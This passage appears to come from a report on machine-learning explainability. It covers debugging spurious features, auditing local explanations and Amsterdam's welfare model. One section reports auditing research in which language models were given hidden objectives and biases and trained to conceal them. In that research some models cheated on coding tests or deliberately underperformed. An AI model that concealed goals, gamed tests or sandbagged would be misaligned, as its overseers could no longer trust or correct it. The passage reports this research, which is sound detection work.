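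People may also make poor use of a faithful explanation. In the Airbnb experiment by Dinu and colleagues, some workers saw the weights of simple linear models, which are exact explanations because the weights are the model. Seeing them did not reliably help workers pick the more accurate model. On data with many empty or zero entries, workers who saw the weights for ridge regression, a type of linear model, picked correctly only 46.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for workers who saw random numbers. The second group may have scored higher because they chose the model with the smaller error on screen, which happened to be right in six of ten cases. On data without such gaps, the weights did slightly better than random numbers, at 55.1% against 49.5%.

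Galinkin describes another experiment, in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident without changing what the reviews meant to a human reader. LIME and integrated gradients gave them no additional help. They did much better with the weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate the language model. One set of weights for all reviews can only roughly describe such a complex model, but the editors could use them to see which words to change.

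## Using explanations to find and fix faults

An explanation that passes the tests above gives a developer reliable information about her model. To repair the model, she also has to work out what in the training caused the fault, change it, and check that the change helped. Researchers have good evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they know about it, but much weaker evidence that explanations lead developers to faults they did not already suspect.

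### A repair from start to finish

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in 2016 to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Suppose a developer has a similar problem with a network that tells huskies from German shepherds. Nine in ten of her husky photographs show snow, and nine in ten of her shepherd photographs show grass.

1. **Notice a failure.** The network labels 92.4% of the test photographs correctly, which looks acceptable. When the developer reads through the errors, however, she sees a lot of huskies on lawns. She works out the accuracy for each combination of breed and background, and gets 40% for huskies on grass.
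2. **Form a hypothesis.** The network may be using snow, or it may be using something that tends to come with snow, such as a thick winter coat. If it uses snow, moving the same dog onto grass should change the label. If it uses the coat, the label should stay the same.
3. **Explain.** She makes heat maps for the class "husky" on photographs with snow, including shepherds that the network mistook for huskies. The maps highlight the ground. This fits the snow hypothesis, but a highlighted patch of snow could also mean that the network responds to any pale background.
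4. **Confirm by changing the input.** She takes 100 correctly labelled huskies in snow and pastes the dogs onto grass. Only 42 keep their label. When she pastes the same dogs onto different snow, 97 keep it, so the editing itself is not to blame. She also puts snow behind 100 correctly labelled shepherds, and the network calls 55 of them huskies. Sand or pale concrete would show whether it needs snow or just a light colour.
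5. **Retrain.** She collects more photographs of huskies on grass and shepherds in snow, or gives more weight to the ones she has.
6. **Measure again.** She calculates the accuracy for each group on new photographs and repeats the pasting test.

The results might look like this.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies in snow | 45% | 98% | 95% |
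| Huskies on grass | 5% | 40% | 84% |
| Shepherds in snow | 5% | 44% | 86% |
| Shepherds on grass | 45% | 98% | 95% |
| All | 100% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

Overall accuracy rises by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at the bottom row could have missed both the fault and the repair. Researchers therefore often report *worst-group accuracy*, which here rises from 40% to 84%. The network became slightly worse on the common combinations, because snow was a useful clue there.

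If she reweights the data, each training photograph can get the weight

w = P(breed) × P / P(breed and background)

Half of the photographs show huskies and half show snow. Huskies in snow make up 45% of the data, so each gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56. Huskies on grass make up 5%, so each gets 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. In a set of 1,000 photographs, the 450 huskies in snow then count as 250, and so do the 50 huskies on grass. Snow no longer predicts the breed in the weighted data. But the 50 photographs of huskies on grass now have a lot of influence, and the network may memorise them.

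*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a *spurious score*, a formal counterpart to the shepherd half of the pasting test. To calculate it, a developer takes images that a network does not assign to a class, adds the suspected signal, and measures the share that the network then assigns to that class. The husky network scores 0.55. In the paper's experiments, a network counted as relying on a signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal tested. Calculating the score requires no explanation, but the developer has to know which signal to add.

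### Retraining can bring the fault back

Removing a spurious feature and retraining the model may not fix the fault. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested this repair on networks that first score an image for readable concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak", and then calculate the label from those scores. The networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. Six people reviewed the networks' learned concepts and marked those that seemed spurious.

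Enouen and Galhotra compared several ways of using these marks, including their own method, CBDebug. CBDebug weights each photograph on the same principle as in the husky example. It also mixes unwanted backgrounds into photographs that fit the bias, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. The table shows accuracy for the worst group. PIP-Net represents concepts as image patches, and the post-hoc model as words.

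| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc concept model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove them and retrain on the same data | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Retrain with new weights only | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| CBDebug (new weights and mixed images) | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone made the post-hoc model worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this model, which had only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the background instead of useful features of the birds, and so had few useful concepts left. After ordinary retraining, "forest" and "tree" were gone from the model's five main concepts for landbirds, but "bamboo", another background concept, had replaced them. After CBDebug, all five concepts described the bird.

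Even the best repair left the post-hoc model wrong on nearly half of the worst group, and its results varied by about 15 points between sessions. A repair can also reduce accuracy elsewhere. In a test on photographs of faces, where a language model marked the spurious concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

The six people had an easier job than most developers because Enouen and Galhotra had told them to look for spurious concepts, and the models came with a list of concepts to inspect.

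### Whether developers notice the fault

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists used SHAP and the additive models in InterpretML. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197. Jude's seminar notes on the paper (2020) summarise the result as a tendency to over-trust the tools. An additive model's graphs describe its calculations exactly, so unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason for over-trust. A data scientist can read a correct graph and still wrongly conclude that the model is sound.

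Explanations also reveal some faults better than others. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by whether they come from the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs it receives in use. They then planted examples of each and checked whether attribution maps revealed them.

The attribution maps worked when the fault was a spurious background. The researchers placed every bird in the training data against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the background.

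The maps did not reveal wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared each image's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The two looked much alike for every method, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so a developer would have no reason to suspect the label. The researchers thought that influence functions, which rank training examples, looked more promising for finding wrong labels, but they had explored them only briefly.

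The maps could mislead when an input was unlike the network's training data. Pictures of clothing sometimes produced similar-looking maps in a network trained on clothing and in one trained on ordinary photographs, even though the two networks' pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the model. Median ratings for a sound model were 3 or 4, depending on the type of map. A model trained on mislabelled data got 1 or 2, but participants said they judged it mainly by its wrong answers, not by the maps. The model that relied on backgrounds got 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

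Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs themselves. A developer without medical training could not do the same with X-rays. It is unclear whether she would pay more attention to the maps or just trust the model.

Developers did better in a study that gave them a more flexible tool. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners and then built an interface for debugging image classifiers. Their test case was a network that identified bird species. In one example, the network recognised a gila woodpecker by the cactus it was standing on. A developer could look at the heat map for one photograph, then check how often the network used cactus pixels across all the photographs it labelled as that species, and whether its answers were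 right when it did.

Two-thirds of the 18 practitioners who tried Balayn and colleagues' interface identified bugs. They combined images with text, and explanations of single photographs with summaries of many. This result is more encouraging than Weber's conclusion, based on surveys of software developers, that existing explanation tools fall short of what developers need. However, Balayn and colleagues set out to explore how people use explanations, not to measure how much explanations help.

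Some of their participants also identified the wrong bugs because they read the explanations as support for what they already believed, which is confirmation bias. This is a good reason not to skip the fourth step of the repair. A developer who expects the cactus to matter can find a heat map that agrees with her, but if she removes the cactus and the label stays the same, she has to reconsider.

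### Known and unknown spurious features

A network's use of snow is much easier to discover for someone who already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues examined this in a 2022 study. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then tried attribution maps, TCAV and influence functions.

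When the researchers gave the network an image with the tag and generated attribution maps for the matching class, the maps highlighted the tag. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. The blur was harder to find, even for someone who knew about it. The maps also often highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. A map can therefore support a suspicion that a network relies on a visible signal, but the developer still needs the pasting test to confirm it.

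To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers explained images without it. They compared a network that relied on the tag with a normal one and concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed the difference. Their evidence for attribution maps is not entirely clear. Most of the similarity scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which they describe as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. But two networks can differ for many reasons, and a developer usually has no second network for comparison.

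Their study of 200 people is more persuasive. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants then rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
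|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had not been told about possible spurious signals, explanations lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily release a model that its testers neither recommended nor rejected. Influence functions also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they may have made people more cautious in general. Only participants who knew about possible signals and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious model. TCAV gives a score for a named concept, which is probably easier to act on than a bright patch in a picture.

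Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain the necessary information even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier:

1. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal, such as a small square in the corner, and 100 that did not.
2. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
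3. They tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the method's score, and guessing would give 0.5.

Using many networks of each kind, rather than comparing just two, forces the classifier to find a difference that holds in general. On small pictures of simple shapes, influence functions scored 0.80 to 0.89, heat maps 0.72 to 0.83, and a method that extracts concepts 0.71 to 0.74. With heat maps, the classifier could tell the kinds of network apart even on images without the signal. For images from the affected class, it was right in 84% to 90% of cases.

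These results show that the information is there, but not how a developer could use it. The classifier learned from networks already labelled as spurious or clean for one particular signal. A developer who could produce such a collection would already know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for new techniques to extract the information for people.

For now, Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to start by listing features the model might wrongly rely on. A developer of the husky network would write down whatever might appear with one breed more than the other, such as snow, collars or a photographer's watermark. She would then generate explanations for the "husky" output on photographs that contain each feature. If nobody thinks of the watermark, she may never test it. Sorting errors by group, as she did in the first step, can lead her to suspect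 the watermark, but only if the test data includes huskies without it.

### What practitioners reported in 2026

Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that much of this work is still informal. Debugging was a goal for 52.9% of respondents, and 70.6% used feature attribution, naming 16 different techniques between them. Respondents mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research supporting the method.

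Many participants had no firm basis for trusting the results: 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, also used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility more than faithfulness, so it could lead a developer to reject an explanation that correctly shows a model relying on something no expert would use.

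Even so, 15 of the 34 respondents (44.1%) said explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 (32.4%) said moderately. These are self-reports, and Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that practitioners are sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. People who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. Even in a random sample this small, the true figure could be 17 points above or below 44.1%.

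Research papers give practitioners little help with this. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a study with users. (The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%.)

### Searching language models for planted behaviours

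No developer can list every way a language model can misbehave. To test how well investigators can find faults without a list, researchers plant an objective or a habit in a model, train the model to conceal it, and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training.

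Such exercises are hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training, which made 56 models in all.

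The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each target with each tool.

| Additional tool | Looks inside the model | Success rate |
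|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Unusual prompts, written by the agent | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Unusual prompts, written in bulk by a second model | No | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the unusual prompts, the agent could write the first words of the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text outside the chat format. These prompts can bring out material that the model has learned to withhold in ordinary conversation. For example, when the model with a bias towards Anthropic wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Using these prompts, it found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the weaker training against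 admitting it. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped.

Internal tools helped with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting the behaviour, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such model was biased against regulating AI, and the agent spotted this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The agent succeeded in eight attempts with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with bulk prompting, which doesn't involve looking inside the model. On models with the stronger training, internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

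Sometimes a tool provided the right evidence but the agent did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it the *tool-to-agent gap*. They expect it may narrow as agents improve.

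These success rates are generous because a run could count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A developer with an unfamiliar model would have to investigate all ten, without knowing whether the list contained the real fault. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a model that has picked up a fault by accident.

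Prompting a model does not always expose its faults, either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also warn that a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find than any of the 14 they planted, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activity.

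## How much an explanation tells an outside auditor about the model

Developers can check an explanation by rerunning, altering or retraining their model. An outside auditor examining a lender's model often has only what the lender hands over, perhaps a file of past applications with a decision and an explanation for each. Suppose the file shows that the lender refused one applicant and that her income counted most against her. The auditor wants to know how the model treats other people, such as whether it would also refuse someone who earned slightly more, or whether it ever relies on neighbourhood. He can answer these questions only if every model that could have produced the file would treat those people the same way.

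### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues built a definition on this idea. The auditor starts with a set F of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. Once he learns the model's output for one applicant, he can discard every function that gives her a different output, which leaves a smaller set, F_predict. Once he also learns the explanation, he can discard every function that would have a different explanation, which leaves F_explain.

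An explanation that rules nothing out is trivial. If a lender explained a score of 0.46 by stating that the score was 0.46, the explanation would be perfectly faithful, but the auditor would learn nothing.

It is also not enough for an explanation to rule out a few functions. A decision tree gives the same output throughout each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An auditor who sees a zero gradient can conclude that no boundary between leaves runs exactly through this applicant. That rules out some trees, but the remaining trees could still treat other applicants in almost any way a tree can. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation *informative* only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

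They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can match random labels. Take n cases, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The *Rademacher complexity* is the average agreement over many samples and tosses:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ largest value, over all f in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the label of case i and f(xᵢ) is the function's output, here between −1 and 1. With two different cases, a set that contains every function can always match both labels, so it scores 1. A set of all constant functions scores 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they differ, which averages 0.5. A set with a single function scores 0, because random labels contradict it as often as they agree with it.

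### Two models with the same gradient

Suppose a lender approves any applicant for whom its model's output is above zero. Let x be an applicant's income relative to that of a refused applicant, who has x = 0. The model could be f(x) = x or g(x) = x − 100x³.

| | f(x) = x | g(x) = x − 100x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
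| Decision at x = 0.2 | Approve | Refuse |

An auditor who has only the output and the gradient at x = 0 can't tell these models apart, so he doesn't know what happens to the person at x = 0.2.

Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is never informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Bending a function that fits the random labels in a tiny area around the applicant can give it the required gradient without changing its output for any of the n cases. The functions that remain possible once the gradient is known can therefore match random labels as well as the full set could. The same is true of functions that stay very close to a straight line but have tiny, steep ripples, because the gradient at one point describes a ripple rather than the line.

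The function's slope must also change slowly, because limiting how steep the function can be still allows its slope to change abruptly. If the lender guarantees that the slope changes by at most β per unit of x, the output at x = 0.2 can differ from 0.2 by at most β × 0.2² / 2, or 0.02β. With β = 5, the output lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the model must approve this person. The guarantee also rules out g, whose slope falls from 1 to −11 between x = 0 and x = 0.2.

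With β = 100, the output could be anywhere from −1.8 to 2.2, so the gradient does not help the auditor. It still counts as informative under the definition because any finite β reduces the complexity at least slightly. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell whether an explanation is informative but not yet how much information it contains.

A provider can also attest an explanation for a whole neighbourhood of inputs around the applicant, for example by stating that the gradient changes no faster than a certain rate within a certain distance. Such an explanation is informative even if the auditor otherwise knows only a limit on the model's steepness.

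### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other common explanations follow a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The function has limited steepness and curvature, or limited steepness and an explanation attested for a neighbourhood |
| SHAP, marginal averaging | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
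| Anchor that holds in less than 100% of cases | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is merely some case with a different decision | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth, or the score changes at a limited rate and the provider reports the counterfactual's score |

SHAP also fails, though the reason is less obvious because SHAP values depend on outputs from across the data. Apart from the model's overall average, they depend only on outputs for combinations of feature values that include at least one of the applicant's own. If the features are exact amounts, almost nobody else in the data shares a value with her. A sufficiently deep tree could therefore produce the required SHAP values for her and still treat everyone else in any way at all.

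The result holds even for additive models, for which SHAP works best. In these models, the credit for income is exactly the height of the income curve at the applicant's income, minus the curve's average. But if the curve can jump anywhere, an auditor who knows its height at $30,000 can infer nothing about its height at $30,001.

The last condition for counterfactuals is a *Lipschitz* limit, which means the score can change by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 2 and the counterfactual's score is 0.1 above the cut-off, the model must also accept everyone within a distance of 0.05 of the counterfactual. An auditor who knew only the decision couldn't conclude this, because the score might be only just above the cut-off.

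Anchors and counterfactuals can be informative even if the model is unrestricted, provided they come with a stronger guarantee. If an anchor holds in 100% of cases, the auditor knows the decision for everyone it covers. If a counterfactual is provably the nearest case with a different decision, the auditor knows that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision she did. However, programs usually look for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

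An explanation that is not informative in this sense may still contain a useful fact. The auditor learns from any correct counterfactual about one more person whom the model would accept, and he can calculate the model's average output from a person's SHAP values and score. But he can't extend these facts to other people. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, according to Günther and colleagues, because a set of individually uninformative explanations is also uninformative.

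The proofs assume an honest provider and perfectly computed explanations. The researchers doubt that today's local explanations are suitable for audits, or for laws such as Article 86 of the EU AI Act, unless the provider adds information about the model.

### Attributions that fit opposite behaviour

An auditor may ask a narrower question, such as whether raising one feature would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what attributions reveal about such questions. Its main theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method whose credits add up in the same way and that treats each feature separately when the model does.

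Even models with only one feature can behave differently and still produce the same explanation. Suppose two models use only income, so income gets all the credit. Both give a score of 0.50 to an applicant who earns $30,000, and both average 0.40 over past applicants, so income gets a credit of +0.10 in each. Yet near $30,000, one model's score might rise with income while the other's falls. The averages can still match because they also depend on people with very different incomes.

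Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any flexible enough set of models, including neural networks of reasonable size, contains such pairs. For any credit a feature receives, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, some model in the set has both.

This limits any test based on the credits. Let sensitivity be the chance that the test detects a real effect of a feature, and specificity the chance that it correctly reports no effect, each for the least favourable model. Then

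specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no test based only on these credits is guaranteed to achieve a better combination. The same limit applies to deciding whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature.

These are worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors among very simple models, the functions axⁿ − x with n fixed and a drawn at random. For some baselines, the sign of the credit gave the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

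They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these responses little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, possibly because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing, though the image test was rather harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature.

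*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs instead. Suppose a feature changes the output by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and the output can change by at most L per unit. By their formula, the chance of detecting this effect with n random queries is

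1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so checking for a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000. An auditor who has only the lender's file can't make these queries.

### Checking explanations against other decisions

An auditor may also have reason to distrust a provider's explanations, because providers can supply misleading ones. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many decisions and explanations an auditor would need in order to check whether the explanations match the model.

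One way to audit an explanation is to treat it as a region around an applicant and a simple rule, then check whether the rule agrees with the model inside that region. An anchor has this form. LIME and gradients imply a linear rule in some neighbourhood, though they often leave its size unstated. SHAP doesn't define a region, so an auditor can't apply this check to SHAP values.

The check works as follows:

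1. The auditor chooses an error rate γ above which an explanation is unacceptable, such as 10%.
2. For each explanation, he finds the other applicants in the file who fall within its region.
3. He counts how often the rule and the lender's actual decision differ for these applicants.
4. He estimates what share of the explanations have an error rate of γ or more.

Suppose the explanation for a refusal is that the model refuses anyone who has arrears on another debt and has spent less than six months in their job. If 50 other applicants in the file meet both conditions and the lender approved three of them, the explanation is wrong for 6% of them, which is acceptable. If no one else in the file meets both conditions, the auditor can't check the explanation.

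The number of cases he needs therefore depends on *locality*, λ, the smallest share of the population that any of the regions covers. In a file of 10,000 applicants, a region that covers 1% of the population contains about 100 of them, while a region that covers one person in a million probably contains nobody except the applicant it explains. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of cases is at most

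1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the relative error he tolerates in γ, and ε₂ is the error he tolerates in the final share. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the second term is a million, so a precise check can be expensive even when the regions are fairly large.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that no method can avoid the dependence on λ. For any method, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if his file is much smaller than 1/λ.

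Regions can become extremely small when there are many features. In the paper's example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation for a case on the outer sphere mislabels some cases if its region is large, because the spheres curve away from its straight boundary. Either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region, or the region covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is a third for two features and one in 19,683 for ten. For forty, it is about one in 4 × 10¹⁸, and no lender will ever have that many applicants.

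The spheres are an artificial case, and explanations of a loan model might cover far more people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an auditor can check anchors for tabular data with few features, but they are more pessimistic about images and other data with many features. An explanation that passes this check may still mislead in some other way, since the check only compares the rule with nearby decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who pool their decisions and explanations can't guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and they call for an independent auditor with more access to the model.

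Access to the model may not be enough to check an anchor. The check requires learning the average decision in the neighbourhood of each case, and *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly when this is possible. Its results support the earlier finding that many small, separate regions make the task hard. They also show that the task can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely, because the average depends on which applicants fall within each region. The auditor therefore also needs data about the people who apply.

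### When explanations save queries

Explanations are more useful to an auditor who can submit their own test applications and trust the answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who knows what type of model the provider uses and wants to find out whether changing a particular feature can ever change a decision.

Without explanations, an auditor could submit random pairs of applications that differ only in a given feature. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

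An auditor needs just one query to work out the relative weights of a linear model from a counterfactual explanation. The nearest case with a different decision lies straight across the model's boundary, so the changes in the counterfactual are proportional to the model's weights. For example, if the counterfactual raises income by three units and savings by four and leaves sex unchanged, the weights for income and savings are in the ratio 3 to 4, and the weight for sex is zero. This works only if the counterfactual is the nearest one. Günther and colleagues found that kind of counterfactual informative even for very complicated models.

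For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path from the top of the tree to the applicant's leaf as the explanation. If the feature being audited isn't on the path, the auditor changes another value so that the next application takes a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes, but the average numbers over 1,000 runs were much lower.

| Data | Levels in the tree | Nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
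|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors also helped on average, although in the worst case they revealed nothing beyond the decision itself. On the census data, typical anchors let an auditor learn a linear model's weights at least as accurately with less than half as many queries.

These findings are compatible with the negative results. A linear model is simple, and a path through a tree describes a region where the decision is always the same, much like an anchor that holds in 100% of cases. Yadav and colleagues tested only linear models and single trees, not boosted trees or neural networks.

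The savings also depend on honest answers. Suppose the auditor trusts the decisions but not the anchors. By the paper's formula, he needs about 18,400 cases to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, how often one anchor holds. Random testing would have answered his original question with about 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors to ignore the explanations if the provider is likely to lie. An auditor can check a counterfactual's decision with one query, but proving that no nearer counterfactual exists can take too much computation for some types of model.

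If the auditor doesn't trust the decisions either, he can't tell from the answers alone whether they come from the model in use. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

### Whether real models are simple enough

The sets of functions in the negative results include some that no lender would use. A model trained on real loans is unlikely to approve people who earn $30,000, refuse those who earn $30,001 and approve those who earn $30,002. An auditor who can rule out such models starts with a smaller set, and explanations may then be informative. Günther and colleagues' definition allows for this because it depends on what the auditor already knows. They also point out that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate, so a provider might be able to guarantee smoothness without giving up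 much performance.

The theorems do not prove that explanations of an ordinary loan model are worthless, because, as Bilodeau and colleagues concede, the structure that training produces might still make attributions more reliable. But the networks in their experiments were ordinary trained ones, and SHAP still did little better than guessing. Realistic training alone is evidently not enough to make attributions reliable for these questions.

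A limit on complexity must also be tight enough for the explanation to be informative. Suppose the lender truthfully reports that its model adds up the outputs of 300 trees, each with at most six levels. Written as a single tree, this model could have up to 1,800 levels. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for trees with at most K levels, but their proof uses samples of at least 2^K cases. That is about a thousand cases for ten levels, and far more than an auditor could collect for 1,800.

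The lender could instead guarantee a limit on how quickly its scores change as the inputs change, or attest that each explanation holds for everyone whose income is within a stated range of the applicant's. Either way, someone would still have to verify the claim by running the model on many inputs. An auditor who can do that can also run the model on the people he is concerned about, and may not need the explanation.

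## What an audit of decisions must examine besides the model's workings

If the lender publishes a readable model, the auditor can see exactly how it computes every score. But he still doesn't know whether the lender labelled its past loans correctly, whether 0.50 is a sensible cut-off, whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups, or whether the lender should be scoring these people at all. Amsterdam came close to this situation when it gave reporters access to Smart Check, a readable model for screening welfare applications.

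### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to an official cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over this first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

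The model was an explainable boosting machine, the additive type built from many tiny trees. Its 15 features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Anyone with the model could work out how much each feature had moved an applicant's score, so the faithfulness of explanations was not a problem.

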